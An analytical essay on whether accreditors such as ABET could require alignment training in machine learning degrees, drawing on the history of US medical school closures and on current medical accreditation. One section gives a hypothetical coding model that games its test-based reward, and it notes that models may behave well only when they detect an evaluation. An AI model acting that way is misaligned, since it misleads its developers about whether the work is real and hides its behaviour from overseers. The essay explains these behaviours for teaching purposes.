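# Could accreditation embed safety and alignment training in machine learning education?

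## What accreditation does, and what alignment training would cover

Accreditation is an outside body's formal judgement that an educational programme meets published standards. It matters a good deal in the United States, where no national ministry controls what universities teach. Private bodies called accreditors set minimum standards instead, and universities apply to them for approval. Accreditors have used this position to add ethics to medical and engineering degrees and security to computing degrees.

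Accreditors could in principle require universities to teach alignment, which means making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, and finding out when they do not. The training would be for machine learning (ML) practitioners, meaning anyone who designs, trains, evaluates or deploys machine learning systems as part of their work. A machine learning system acquires its behaviour from data or from trial and error, while older software follows rules that a programmer wrote. No known study measures whether an alignment requirement would make these practitioners more competent or their systems less harmful. Any answer is an inference from professions in which accreditors have tried something similar, and it depends first on what power an accreditor has over a university.

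### How an ABET review works

ABET, formally the Accreditation Board for Engineering and Technology, is the American accreditor of engineering and computing degrees. It is a non-profit federation of professional societies. By its own count, more than 2,000 volunteers from universities, industry and government carry out its reviews. As of October 2024, it accredited 4,773 programmes at 930 institutions in 42 countries and regions, according to ABET's *99 Additional Programs Accredited in 2023-2024 Cycle*.

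Reviews start from two kinds of published criteria. Each of ABET's four commissions, including the Computing Accreditation Commission, has general criteria that apply to every programme it reviews. Program criteria add requirements for a single discipline. Under ABET's *Accreditation Policy and Procedure Manual* (2026), a programme whose name implies a specialisation must meet the program criteria for it. A cybersecurity degree therefore has to meet the cybersecurity criteria, but a computer science degree with a security track does not. A requirement meant to reach all computing students would have to be in the general criteria.

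The criteria are also stricter about student outcomes than about curriculum topics. Student outcomes are things graduates must be able to do, and the programme must assess whether they can, whereas it only has to cover the curriculum topics. ABET's *Criteria for Accrediting Computing Programs* (2025) specifies topics without prescribing courses, so a department may teach a subject in its own course or spread it across several others.

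New program criteria usually start with ABET's member societies. According to CSAB, the lead society for several computing disciplines, the societies submit a draft to the commission, and if the commission approves it, ABET's delegation for that field gives it two readings and a final vote. ABET also publishes any substantive change for at least 180 days of public comment.

The review itself is voluntary and runs to a fixed calendar:

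1. The university asks for a review by 31 January. The programme must already have produced at least one graduate, so a new degree runs for some time before anyone from ABET looks at it.
2. By 1 July the programme submits a self-study, a report in which it explains how it meets each criterion.
3. Between September and December a team visits, normally for three days. It typically has a chair and one evaluator for each programme under review. They interview staff and students, read graded student work and look for evidence that students attain the outcomes.
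4. ABET sends the university a draft statement of findings, and the university has 30 days to correct errors or report repairs.
5. The commission decides at its meeting the following July, and the university has the result by 31 August, some nineteen months after the request.

The consequences of a shortcoming depend on how ABET grades it. A programme with no serious shortcomings has its next full review in six years. A "weakness" means that the programme complies, but not strongly enough, and it brings a follow-up after about two years. A "deficiency" means that the programme fails a criterion. An accredited programme with a deficiency usually keeps its status for two more years under a "show-cause" action, during which it must tell its students and faculty what is wrong and how it plans to fix it. ABET cannot take that action twice in a row for the same deficiency. It normally refuses accreditation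 only if the deficiency remains after the show-cause action, or if a new programme fails its first review. The programme can then ask for another visit, request a reconsideration or appeal.

Refusals seem to be rare among American accreditors generally. Ithaka S+R's *Understanding the Federal Role in Higher Education Accreditation* cites a 2014 report by the US Government Accountability Office, which found that accreditors sanctioned about 8% of accredited schools over four and a half years and withdrew accreditation from about 1%. Those figures concern whole institutions, but they fit ABET's procedure, which gives a failing programme time and several chances to improve. The pressure on a department comes mostly from follow-up visits, paperwork and having to explain itself to its own students.

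ABET publishes whether a programme holds accreditation, but it keeps its correspondence with the university confidential. Outside researchers therefore cannot look up how a department satisfied the ethics outcome, or whether the evaluator found the evidence thin.

### Institutions, licences and certificates

ABET accredits individual degree programmes, whereas other accreditors assess whole institutions. Far more money depends on institutional accreditation. According to the Congressional Research Service's *An Overview of Accreditation of Higher Education in the United States* (2024), a college must be accredited by an agency that the US Department of Education recognises before its students can use the main federal aid programmes, which made about $114 billion available in the 2023 fiscal year. Institutional accreditation does not guarantee the quality of any one degree. A university whose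 computing degree loses ABET accreditation also keeps its access to federal aid as long as the institution itself stays in good standing.

Licensing and certification apply to people. A licence is a legal permission that a person needs to do certain work. A certificate is a credential earned, usually by choice, after training or an examination. Accreditation has the most influence where a licence depends on it, because students will then avoid a programme that lacks it.

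Engineering comes close to this. American states license engineers, and ABET's *Licensure, Registration & Certification* describes graduation from an accredited programme as an almost universal requirement. Some states license other graduates, but may require four to eight more years of work experience. The federal government's rules for hiring engineers are looser. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission's notice *All Professional Engineering Positions 0800* sets out the government-wide standard. An engineering degree qualifies if it includes a set list of coursework, or if it comes from a school of engineering with at least one ABET-accredited programme, even if the degree's own programme is not accredited.

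Accreditation has an even weaker hold in computing. For years the US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) gave graduates with ABET-accredited computer science degrees the simplest route to its examination for patent practitioners. Since May 2023 it has accepted any Bachelor of Science in computer science from an accredited university. USPTO's *Expanding Admission Criteria for Registration To Practice in Patent Cases* (2023) records 14 responses to the proposal, the overwhelming majority in favour on the ground that ABET accreditation conveyed no perceivable benefit. So few responses, many perhaps from people in the patent business, are a poor guide to what technology employers think. But the change removed one of the few official advantages of an accredited computing degree, and ABET still cites the old rule as an example of the value of accreditation.

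In October 2026, the Education Department released new rules for accreditors that take effect in July 2027. Spitalniak (2026), in *Final accreditation rule sets the stage for system overhaul*, explains that a new accreditor will no longer need two years of activity before it seeks federal recognition. It can qualify by meeting other conditions, such as having standards and procedures in place and at least one application. This could help a body created to accredit AI degrees. Accreditors also face pressure not to add requirements. Blake (2026), in *How Will Trump’s New Rule Change Programmatic Accreditation?*, reports broad agreement among policy experts that trade groups have too much influence over certain accreditors, and that students spend more time and money as a result. An accreditor that proposed a compulsory new subject would have to show that it justified the added class time.

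### From a written requirement to less harm

An accreditor's requirement would make the world safer only if it changed what departments teach, that teaching changed what students can do, graduates worked differently as a result, and the difference in their work reduced harm. Separate kinds of evidence bear on each step.

| Link | Evidence that bears on it | How the evidence can mislead |
|---|---|---|
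| Requirement to teaching | Surveys of syllabuses and teachers, before and after | Departments can relabel material they already taught |
| Teaching to ability | Tests and graded projects; more weakly, students' ratings of themselves | Students may learn what the examination asks for and soon forget it |
| Ability to conduct at work | Employers' ratings, audits of finished work, misconduct records | Misconduct records contain only what somebody caught |
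| Conduct to harm | Accident, injury or death rates | Rates move for many other reasons, and rare disasters leave few data |

The first link is the easiest to study, and accreditors have the most control over it. But a change in syllabuses isn't enough to call a requirement a success, because each later link depends on something outside the accreditor's control. A graduate may know how to test a model for unintended behaviour but join a company whose release schedule leaves no time for the test. Or the company may run the test, but the serious harm may come from a different company, whose engineers never took an accredited degree.

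Losses at each link also compound. In an invented example, 80% of students attend programmes that actually change their teaching, half of those students acquire the skill, and half of those who acquire it use it at work. Only 20% of graduates then work differently (0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5). The effect on harm could be smaller than that if the other 80% work on the riskiest systems, or larger if one trained person on a team is enough to catch a fault.

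Changes in outcomes such as deaths are hard to attribute to an accreditation requirement. If deaths fall in the decade after an accreditor acts, better equipment or a new law may be responsible, and the requirement can be credited only if teaching changed first and then practice. Since ABET reviews each programme every six years, programmes are first reviewed against a new criterion in different years, and a researcher can compare those already reviewed against it with those that have not been. This comparison is imperfect because departments know about a new criterion years ahead and may change early.

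### Alignment and its neighbours

Alignment training would cover how a model can score well in training without learning to do what its developers wanted. Suppose a company wants a model that writes working software. Nobody has time to judge every attempt by hand, so an automatic system runs the model's code against a set of tests and awards points for each test passed. Training strengthens whatever behaviour is rewarded. Correct code gets points, but so does code that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected answers. If the model finds this shortcut, its score will rise while its software still doesn't work for real users, and a developer who watches only the score will think the training went well.

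Alignment competence is the ability to recognise, test for and reduce unintended behaviour of this kind. In the example, a competent developer would keep some tests out of training, compare the model's scores on those tests and the training tests, read a sample of the highest-scoring code, then fix the reward and check again. Other cases are harder. For example, a capable model may behave well whenever it detects signs of an evaluation, so held-back tests show little about its behaviour elsewhere.

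Accreditors and regulators already know three subjects closely related to alignment, but teaching those subjects would not necessarily cover it.

AI ethics deals with which goals are worth pursuing and who is harmed in the process, for example whether a company should build a system for ranking job applicants at all, or whose photographs it may use. The coding model cheated even though its developers' goal was blameless, whereas a surveillance system may do exactly what its developers and users want and still be indefensible. Ethics and alignment overlap when the intentions of developers, users and the public conflict, because somebody then has to decide whose intentions count.

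Security deals with outside adversaries who might steal the model, poison its training data or trick it with a malicious instruction. The coding example has no such adversary, since the fault came from the company's own reward. The skills still overlap, because security and alignment both require the habit of looking for how a system will fail under pressure.

Product safety is the broadest of the three. It covers any harm a finished product causes in use, whether the source is misalignment, a broken sensor, a confusing screen or something else. A medical model with the right objective can still miscalculate a dose. It is then unsafe but not misaligned in the sense of the coding example, and the remedy may be more data or a human check on the dose rather than a change to the model's objective.

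These distinctions matter to anyone drafting a criterion. ABET already requires every accredited bachelor's programme in computing to produce graduates who can make informed judgements based on legal and ethical principles. The curriculum must also cover security and privacy, and the effects of computing on individuals, organisations and society. Proposed program criteria for degrees in AI and machine learning would add to these general criteria. But a department could meet the general criteria with a seminar on professional codes of conduct, a course on encryption and a unit about automation and jobs, and its students could graduate without ever looking for a flaw in a reward function.

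## The closing of weak American medical schools, 1905–1915

Between 1905 and 1915, closures and mergers reduced the number of medical schools in the United States by about 40%, according to *The Effect of Flexner-Era Medical School Closures on Physician Geographic Distribution* (Schmick, 2022). This is a rare case in which researchers have traced the effects of educational standards to death rates.

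The American Medical Association (AMA), the main professional society for doctors, rated medical schools. Abraham Flexner, an educator without a medical degree, described their failings in a 1910 report for the Carnegie Foundation. Foundations gave money to schools that could meet the new standards, and state licensing boards refused to license graduates of the worst schools. Without the boards, a school could have ignored a bad rating as long as students kept paying tuition.

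### Schools that lived on fees

Opening a medical school was easy in the nineteenth century. As Moehling, Niemesh and Thomasson (2019) explain in *Shut Down and Shut Out*, states granted charters even to schools with no affiliated hospital or university, and most states let anyone with a degree from a chartered school practise medicine. The teachers often owned the school and drew their income from student fees, so they earned more by admitting more students.

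Flexner (1910), in *Medical Education in the United States and Canada*, described all 155 medical schools in the two countries. One in Los Angeles had 27 teachers, 9 students and an income of about $1,060 a year. Its anatomy equipment was a small box of bones and the dried remains of one cadaver. Fifty-six of the schools had incomes below $10,000 a year, which Flexner thought too little to teach medicine at all.

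Patients put little pressure on these schools. In the introduction to Flexner's report, Henry Pritchett, president of the Carnegie Foundation, complained that Americans hardly ever asked how their doctor had trained. Publicity may not have helped much either, at least with doctors already in practice. In *Reporting versus Reputation*, Andrews (2022) used Flexner's verdicts to study whether an authoritative report can persuade patients to switch between licensed doctors. The main obstacles were doctors' established reputations and patients' existing beliefs.

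### How a bad rating could close a school

In 1904 the AMA set up a Council on Medical Education, which surveyed the schools and approved only 82 of 160, by the count in *The Revisions of the First Autobiography of AT Still*. The AMA then graded the schools A (acceptable), B (needing improvement) or C (needing complete reorganisation).

The AMA had no legal power over a school, but state boards decided who could practise medicine. By 1914, Moehling and colleagues report, 31 states refused to license doctors from C-rated schools. A refusal would have worked on a school roughly like this:

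1. The board turned away the school's graduates, however much any one of them knew.
2. Applicants found out that the degree would not let them practise in that state, and those who could get into another school went there.
3. Fee income fell. Most weak schools had no endowment and no support from a university, so fees paid for nearly everything.
4. To win recognition back, the school needed laboratories, full-time teachers and access to a hospital, and it now had less money to pay for them.
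5. The owners found a university or donor to take on the cost, merged with another school, or closed.

Flexner predicted in 1910 that a board's refusal would fall "with crushing effect" on a school. Enrolment figures from 1913 fit that prediction. *Topics of Public Interest* (1913), a medical journal's summary of the AMA's annual report, reported that about a quarter of schools were in class C but had only 10% of the students. Many of these schools were probably small before they were rated, so the ratings cannot explain the whole gap.

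Boards also examined each graduate. A hard enough examination might have made school ratings unnecessary, but most examinations were written, and publishers sold books of past questions with answers. The Chicago school whose graduates did best in state board examinations in 1906 was, in Flexner's judgement, the worst in the city. It had no entrance requirement, no laboratory teaching and no connection to a hospital. *The History of the Federation of State Medical Boards* (Chaudhry and Johnson, 2012) puts the pass rate in state examinations at 78–81% between 1904 and 1914. The army's medical corps, whose tests were probably harder and included more practical work, failed 72% of its 1,512 candidates between 1888 and 1909. A board that relied only on its written examination would have licensed people who had learned the answers but had hardly ever examined a patient.

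State boards took up the idea of judging the school as well. According to *National Confederation of State Medical Examining and Licensing Boards* (1911), they heard Flexner speak at their national meeting in February 1911 and adopted three of his recommendations: to insist on a proper education before medical school, refuse to recognise poorly equipped schools, and hold practical examinations. The Supreme Court had already given medical licensing a firm legal basis in *Dent v. West Virginia* (1889). Johnson (2019), in *Finding Historical Context in Medical Regulation*, cites the historian James Mohr's view that the Court was betting on scientific training for doctors, expecting patients to benefit later as medicine advanced.

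A board could also pressure schools in other states, because graduates moved. In 1914 only 31 schools were recognized by every state board. That year Pennsylvania's board warned Tufts, in Massachusetts, that it would stop examining Tufts graduates if the school kept admitting students "on condition", meaning before they had met all the entry requirements. Tufts had an A rating from the AMA at the time.

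### Ratings or rising costs

Historians disagree about how many schools closed because of the ratings and the licensing boards, and how many would have closed anyway because medicine had become too expensive to teach.

The costs were certainly too high for a school that relied on students' fees. Lectures were cheap, but laboratories, hospital wards and full-time professors were expensive. Moehling and colleagues note that full-time departments of medicine, surgery and paediatrics at Johns Hopkins cost $110,000 a year in 1913, of which patients' fees covered only $10,000. In 1919 the General Education Board, a Rockefeller foundation, estimated that even a small modern school would need at least $1 million.

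The timing seems to support the cost explanation too. By Flexner's count, the number of schools had already fallen by about 10% between 1904 and 1909, from a peak of 166, and the number of students had fallen from 28,142 to 22,145. Moehling and colleagues also found that schools with a four-year course, longer terms and more students in 1894, a decade before the AMA created its council, were more likely to survive until 1920.

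However, an early decline does not rule out the influence of licensing boards, because some were already active. Illinois published a list of approved schools, and boards elsewhere often used it. Johnson cites a 2008 statistical analysis in which Lynn Miller and Richard Weiss identified that list as the most important driver of improvements in medical education in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries.

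The two explanations are hard to separate because a school without money for laboratories would get a poor rating, which would then drive students away. Foundations widened the gap between rich and poor schools. Flexner argued that about thirty schools could train the 2,000 doctors the country needed each year, and that donors should concentrate on a small number of schools. Alfred Tauber, a philosopher of medicine quoted by the libertarian outlet Mises Wire, lists both foundation support and licensing tied to accreditation as parts of Flexner's programme.

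Rising costs probably made many schools vulnerable, while the boards stopped them from surviving on cheap teaching. Schools could still profit from cheap teaching where a board was lax. Chaudhry and Johnson describe a Kansas City school that was still selling poor training in the 1920s. Some of its graduates got licences from a separate Connecticut board for "eclectic" physicians, a medical sect, after the school received advance copies of the board's examination. When a newspaper exposed the arrangement, Connecticut revoked 175 licences and replaced the whole board.

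### The effect on deaths

The closures could have harmed patients by leaving them with fewer doctors, or helped them by leaving them with fewer bad ones. *Medical School Closures, Market Adjustment, and Mortality in the Flexner Report Era* (Clay, Miller and colleagues, 2025) examines which effect was larger in counties across the United States between 1900 and 1930.

They first measured how exposed each county was to the closures. This measure varied with the county's distance from the schools that closed, how many graduates those schools had been producing, and when they closed. A county's exposure therefore rose sharply when a large school nearby shut down, and hardly at all when a small or distant one did.

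Distance matters because doctors tended to settle near where they had trained. An earlier version of the work, *Medical School Closures and Health Care Market Adjustment* (Clay, Miller and colleagues, 2023), reported that about 90% of graduates practised within 200 miles of their school. It counted each school's graduates from 1901 to 1904, before the main wave of closures, to estimate how many new doctors a county stood to lose.

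The researchers then compared changes over time in more and less exposed counties, a method called difference-in-differences. In a hypothetical case where infant mortality fell by 20% in heavily exposed counties and by 15% in the others, they would attribute the extra five percentage points to the closures. Improvements that reached the whole country equally would appear in both figures and cancel out.

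Closures within 300 miles reduced the number of physicians per person by 4%, even though some doctors moved to fill the gaps and others delayed retirement. Yet infant mortality fell by 8% and mortality at other ages by 4%. The 2023 estimates, which used a 200-mile radius, were smaller, with 2.3% fewer physicians in the average county and declines of 4.2% in infant mortality and 3% in total mortality. Physician numbers and mortality fell in both versions, but the size of the effect is less certain than its direction.

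Clay and colleagues cautiously write that cutting the supply of poorly trained physicians "may have reduced mortality". They infer the doctors' poor quality from the fact that deaths fell when there were fewer doctors, because county records do not show which doctor treated which patient. If heavily exposed counties also happened to get clean water or safer milk sooner, some of the apparent benefit of the closures would be due to those improvements instead. In the 2023 version, they also found that the number of professional nurses grew more slowly in exposed counties, while the number of practical nurses, who had less formal training, grew faster.

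Other research makes the explanation more believable. According to Moehling and colleagues, Marc Law and Sukkoo Kim found in 2005 that early state licensing laws reduced deaths from diseases that physicians could treat. Cleaner water would be less likely to produce that pattern, since it would also prevent diseases that doctors could do little about.

This evidence concerns the removal of poorly trained doctors and does not show what happens when schools add a subject to the syllabus. The exposure measure counts graduates who stopped arriving in a county, so a county could score high even if no surviving school had changed its teaching. The surviving schools did improve their teaching, and their graduates may have replaced some of the missing doctors, so better training could explain part of the fall in deaths. But the study does not compare doctors who took an extra course with doctors who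 did not.

Requiring machine learning degrees to cover alignment for accreditation would be a much milder change than closing schools. The same people would enter the field, having studied one more subject, and anyone who had skipped it could still find work because software engineers do not generally need a licence. The 8% fall in infant mortality therefore doesn't indicate what such a requirement would achieve.

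### Who was shut out

The new standards also kept out people who would have made good doctors. Protecting patients was not the only motive for the standards. At the boards' 1911 meeting, F. C. Waite of Cleveland complained that an excess of graduates lowered doctors' average income and would drive able young men away from the profession.

Black students lost most of the schools that would train them. Flexner counted seven medical schools for Black students and thought only two, Howard and Meharry, worth developing. The other five had closed by 1923. Prejudice shaped his view of what Black medical schools were for. He expected Black doctors to treat only Black patients, wanted their training to stress hygiene rather than surgery, and gave protecting white neighbours from infection as one reason to train them.

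Campbell, Corral and colleagues (2020), in *Projected Estimates of African American Medical Graduates*, estimated how many doctors those five schools might have trained by 2019. They started from each school's average output, which ranged from about 3 to 11 graduates a year, and assumed steady growth up to a ceiling of 100 a year. Growth at the pace of Howard and Meharry since 1930 gives 27,773 additional graduates. Growth at the faster pace of Morehouse, a newer Black medical school, gives 35,315. By 2019 all five schools would have reached the ceiling, for a total of 500 graduates that year. About 71% of graduates at today's Black medical schools are Black, which gives 355 more Black doctors that year, an increase of 29%.

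These projections depend heavily on the assumption that tiny schools would have found the money to grow for a century. Howard and Meharry may have grown partly because donors concentrated on them. When Campbell and colleagues included only the two schools still operating in 1912, the total fell to between 10,587 and 13,403.

It is also unclear how much of the loss to blame on Flexner. *The Xavier Ochsner College of Medicine*, an article about a new medical school, calls him the most influential factor in the demise of Black medical schools. But Campbell and colleagues list 13 that closed, most of which had shut or moved before his report appeared. Money was short, segregation limited students' earlier schooling, and a high school diploma requirement was already reducing enrolment in 1906. A seemingly equal standard did more damage to schools whose students had been denied a good education.

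Women's share of American doctors also fell, from 6% in 1900 to 4% in 1940, and did not recover until after 1960. Moehling and colleagues attribute the decline partly to the school closures. Of the schools operating in 1893–94, 78% of those where women made up at least a fifth of students had closed by 1920, compared with 58% of the rest. The difference disappeared once the researchers controlled for the schools' resources and the rigour of their courses. Women had tended to study at smaller and poorer schools, which were the most likely to fail.

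Surviving schools then admitted fewer women. When a school began to require two years of college before entry, women's share of its students fell by about 2 percentage points, from a base of about 5%. A shortage of qualified women does not seem to explain this, because the gap between the numbers of men and women earning college degrees changed little except during the First World War. Several schools also admitted many more women during the war, then cut the number afterwards. Moehling and colleagues suspect discrimination, which became easier for the surviving schools when they had fewer competitors, but they have no applicant records to test this.

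Even very experienced women could fall short of the new entry requirements. *Blue plaque review series*, a biographical article, describes the case of Mabel FitzGerald, who applied to Cornell's medical school in 1910. She had more than 1,700 hours of medical education, nine scientific publications and three years of clinical training with William Osler, one of the best-known physicians of the time. Cornell rejected her because she lacked courses in physics and biological chemistry, although she had already published research in biological chemistry.

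The standards probably reduced the supply of rural doctors too, though the evidence is less direct. Longer training cost more and was harder for people from the countryside to reach. Flexner observed that students tended to study medicine in their own state or region, but he still wanted Dartmouth, Bowdoin and Vermont to give up their clinical teaching because small towns could not supply enough patients for students to learn from. Clay and colleagues estimated in 2023 that the closures left the average county with 10% fewer young physicians by 1930. Both that average and the fall in mortality cover cities as well as farming counties, so some remote places may have lost their only doctor without seeing mortality fall.

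## Ethics, competencies and working hours in the training of doctors

The standards that forced weak American medical schools to close a century ago concerned laboratories, entry requirements and access to hospitals. Today's accreditors also set requirements for how students behave, what skills they acquire and how long they may work at a stretch. Two bodies set most of these requirements in the United States. The Liaison Committee on Medical Education (LCME) accredits medical schools, and the Accreditation Council for Graduate Medical Education (ACGME) accredits residencies, the years of supervised hospital work that follow medical school. Their requirements are more like a possible alignment requirement than the earlier standards were.

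### Courses in medical ethics

The Liaison Committee on Medical Education has required medical schools to teach ethics since 1985, according to *The failure of medical education to develop moral reasoning in medical students*. The committee let each school decide how to teach it, and no common curriculum followed.

The current wording is still broad. LCME's *Functions and Structure of a Medical School* (2026), which takes effect in July 2027, requires instruction and practical experience in professionalism, human values and medical ethics, both before and after students start seeing patients. Students must also behave ethically towards patients, their families and others involved in care. The standards set a minimum of 130 weeks for the whole programme but no minimum for ethics. They also require schools to cover the appropriate use of artificial intelligence in diagnosis and patient management,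 so at least one accreditor has already written AI into a professional curriculum.

Under an earlier version of LCME's ethics requirement, reproduced in *7.7 Medical Ethics*, schools had to describe where they taught and assessed ethical principles, explain how they dealt with students' ethical breaches, and supply their assessment instruments. A reviewer could tell from this evidence whether a school taught and tested ethics, but not whether its graduates treated patients any better.

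Germany made ethics compulsory for medical students through law rather than through an accreditor. According to *Medical Students’ Development of Ethical Judgment*, the Medical Licensure Act introduced the requirement in 2002, and medical schools must assess their students in a combined subject of ethics, history and theory of medicine.

Moreira, Teixeira and colleagues (2021), in *Effectiveness of medical ethics education*, reviewed 26 studies published between 1990 and 2017 of ethics courses for medical students, residents and senior doctors. Participants improved significantly in 19 studies. Four found no significant change, and three had mixed results.

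Most of the improvement was measured with questionnaires, which 21 studies used, or knowledge tests, which 13 used. Many of the questionnaires were about participants' own confidence or attitudes. Only two studies used a practical examination, in which students work through simulated clinical situations. All four studies that found no effect had measured attitudes or behaviour, but the reviewers could not link success to any particular outcome or teaching method.

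The designs were weak as well. Only 11 studies had a control group, and only five described random assignment. Without a control group, a researcher who tests students before and after an ethics course cannot tell whether they changed because of the course or because of their other experience during those months. Many participants were volunteers, who may have cared more about ethics than their classmates. Eight studies tested people again months or years later. The gains lasted in four and did not last in three. In the eighth, whether they lasted depended on the measure.

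Ethics courses therefore probably improve students' knowledge and confidence, at least for a while. There is much less evidence that patients benefit. The studies also cannot isolate the effect of LCME's requirement, because they evaluated particular courses, and schools might have offered some of these anyway.

### What students learn from senior doctors

Many medical educators believe that students learn more about ethics from watching senior doctors than from lectures, and they call what students learn this way the hidden curriculum. For example, a lecturer may teach that patients must understand an operation before they agree to it. If a student then sees a surgeon get a consent form signed in thirty seconds without objection from anyone, the student may conclude that the rule matters only for the exam.

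Moreira and colleagues call this gap between teaching and example one of the main challenges in ethics education. Yet only two of the 26 studies they reviewed tested courses for senior doctors. *Faculty as Stewards of Professional Standards in Medical Education*, a conference presentation by Bassey-Linus and Akunyili (2026), also cites studies in which the behaviour of teaching staff shaped students' views of professionalism more than formal courses did.

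Some students seem to become less alert to ethical problems as their training goes on. *Does medical education erode medical trainees' ethical attitude and behavior?* describes this "ethical erosion" as a serious problem in several countries, including the United States, Britain and Canada. This erosion is difficult to measure. In 1989, Philip Hébert of the University of Toronto gave students a short clinical case containing seven to nine ethical issues and counted how many they identified, regardless of what they wrote about each one. A student could score badly out of indifference, tiredness or haste, so a low score is weak evidence of how the student would treat a patient.

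The hidden curriculum could plausibly explain why good courses might have little effect on conduct. But this explanation is hard to test, because researchers cannot ethically assign students at random to work under dishonest surgeons.

LCME does try to influence what happens on the wards. Under the 2027 standards, a school and its partner hospitals must periodically evaluate the "learning environment", identify what helps or harms professional standards there, and promptly correct violations. LCME's draft for the following year shortens this to a shared responsibility to create and maintain a positive learning environment. LCME's *Call for Public Comment on Proposed Changes* (2026) presents the draft as part of an effort to streamline the standards and invites comment from July to September 2026. NTD's *National Medical School Accreditor Scrapping DEI Requirements* (2026) reported that LCME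 had already dropped its references to diversity and bias that March. If LCME adopts the shorter wording on the learning environment, reviewers will have fewer specific duties to check.

An accreditor of computing degrees would find it harder than LCME does to influence the workplace. Medical students train in hospitals before they graduate, and LCME requires written agreements that make those hospitals partly responsible for the learning environment. Computing students mostly start work after they graduate, at companies that have no such agreement with their university, so the accreditor would have no formal way to object if a new engineer's manager treated alignment tests as a formality.

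### Early signs of misconduct

Students' behaviour seems to predict misconduct later in their careers. In *Disciplinary Action by Medical Boards and Prior Behavior in Medical School*, Papadakis, Teherani and colleagues (2005) compared 235 graduates of three medical schools whom state boards had disciplined between 1990 and 2003 with 469 others from the same schools and graduation years.

UCSF's *Disciplined Physicians Showed Warning Signs in Medical School* (2005) reported that disciplined doctors were three times as likely as other doctors to have behaved unprofessionally in medical school. One warning sign was repeatedly failing to accept criticism. California Healthline's *Disciplinary Actions Against Physicians Linked With Unprofessional Behaviors in Medical School* reported that unprofessional behaviour predicted later discipline better than grades or test scores did.

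The researchers matched doctors by school and year, so both groups had probably received much the same ethics teaching. The formal curriculum is therefore unlikely to explain the difference between them. Character, experiences on the wards, or how a school responded when a student first caused trouble may explain it.

Even so, a bad record would be a poor reason to expel a student. HealthDay's *Bad Students Can Turn Out to Be Bad Doctors* reports that 0.3% of about 725,000 American doctors face discipline. If that is an annual figure, as seems likely, tripling it for students with a bad record gives a risk of about 1% a year. Most of them would then never be disciplined, even over a thirty-year career. The finding better supports watching how students behave and helping them early, which a written ethics examination cannot do.

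### Residents' ratings and their patients' health

ACGME expects residents to develop six competencies: patient care, medical knowledge, professionalism, communication, learning from their own practice, and working within the wider health system. Since 2013 it has required every residency programme to rate each resident on "milestones", which divide these competencies into more specific skills. Vascular surgery residents, for example, receive 31 ratings on a five-point scale, where level 4 means the resident is ready to work unsupervised.

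*Accreditation Council for Graduate Medical Education Milestone Training Ratings* (Smith, Yamazaki and colleagues, 2024) traces the milestone system to concerns about medical errors and uneven care. It also reports that programme directors and trainees worry about the system's cost, given the limited evidence that it improves training. But the ratings give researchers a national record of individual trainees, which they can compare with what later happens to those doctors' patients.

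The largest of these comparisons, *Associations of Internal Medicine Residency Milestone Ratings and Certification Examination Scores* (Gray, Vandergrift and colleagues, 2024), followed 6,898 newly trained hospital doctors through about 455,000 hospital stays by older patients. It found that patients of highly rated doctors were no less likely to die or return to hospital than patients of doctors with low ratings. The estimated death rate within seven days was 2.7% higher for patients of highly rated doctors, but the margin of error ran from 5.2% lower to 10.6% higher, so a small benefit remains possible.

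Scores on the specialty's certification examination did predict patient outcomes. Patients whose doctors scored in the top quarter were 8% less likely to die within seven days than patients of doctors in the bottom quarter. Since 3.5% of all patients died in that period, the difference is roughly three deaths per 1,000 hospital stays. Patients of the top scorers also returned to hospital less often within a week, but this difference was no longer clear after 30 days.

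The examination may work better because every doctor sits the same one. Milestone ratings come from each programme's own staff, who may rate generously or use the scale differently from staff elsewhere. In the vascular surgery data that Smith and colleagues analysed, programmes' average ratings ranged from 2.99 to 4.97. When a programme gives almost everyone a 5, its ratings do little to distinguish the better doctors from the rest.

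Smith and colleagues accounted for these differences between programmes. They matched 327 vascular surgeons with 4,213 operations to repair a weakened main artery, and compared the surgeons' complication rates with their ratings six months before they finished training. In programmes with an average rating of 3.5, a surgeon rated one point lower had twice the odds of a major complication. Ratings and complications had no clear relationship in programmes that averaged 3.75 or more, and the typical programme averaged close to 4.

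The researchers suggest that programmes with low averages may have used the full scale more honestly. That could well be right, but the data are limited. Half of the surgeons had done eight operations or fewer, and about one operation in ten led to a major complication, which means many surgeons would have had none by chance alone. Several of the researchers also worked for ACGME, which has an interest in showing that its ratings are useful.

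Ratings of doctors' professionalism and communication seem to predict how patients feel about them. *Trainee-Physician Milestones Ratings and Patient Experience Surveys in Early Unsupervised Practice* (Chen, Mylod and colleagues, 2025) compared the ratings of 1,349 doctors with about 88,000 patient surveys from their first year of independent work. Doctors with higher professionalism ratings received the best possible overall score from 83.3% of patients, against 80.4% for those with lower ratings. The gap for communication ratings was similar. Some of the researchers also worked for ACGME. They had usable surveys for fewer than 3% of the trainees they started with, and two thirds of the doctors they studied were in family medicine.

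Chen and colleagues also describe conflicting results in general surgery. One group found no relationship between combined milestone ratings and deaths or complications, while another used machine learning to search a larger set of ratings and found that some individual ratings predicted these outcomes. A search through many ratings is more likely to find a relationship by chance, so the second result needs confirmation in new data. ACGME (2025) accepts that more research is needed to connect the ratings to clinical outcomes.

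This matters for alignment because ABET, the accreditor of computing degrees, also leaves assessment to each programme. A department could report that all its students can find a flaw in a reward function, but a reviewer would struggle to compare that claim with another department's. A shared examination would make this easier. However, the results from medicine do not prove that an examination would improve anyone's work, because doctors with high scores may have been more able from the start.

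### The lasting effect of where a doctor trained

Residency programmes differ greatly in how well their graduates perform, even though they must meet similar accreditation requirements. Smith and colleagues cite earlier research that linked obstetricians' complication rates to the programmes where they trained. It covered 4.9 million deliveries in Florida and New York between 1992 and 2007, by 4,124 obstetricians from 107 American programmes. Women whose obstetricians came from the worst programmes had a 13.6% risk of a major complication, about a third higher than the 10.3% risk for women whose obstetricians came from the best.

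Part of this gap may exist before training begins, because the best programmes can choose the strongest applicants. A doctor's current hospital could also matter more than the one where the doctor trained. Researchers can partly separate the effects of the two hospitals by studying doctors who move. *Association of Regional Practice Environment Intensity and the Ability of Internists* followed specialists in internal medicine who took their first certification examination in 2002, and 72% of them were later working in a different region from where they had trained.

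If training explains much of the gap among obstetricians, the quality of a programme has lasting effects that accreditation does not even out. An accreditor can require every programme to cover a subject, but it cannot easily give every programme the same teachers, patients and habits. Researchers can also learn little from this comparison about the value of accreditation as a whole, because that would require similar doctors from unaccredited programmes, and the United States has few of them.

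### A limit that anyone could check

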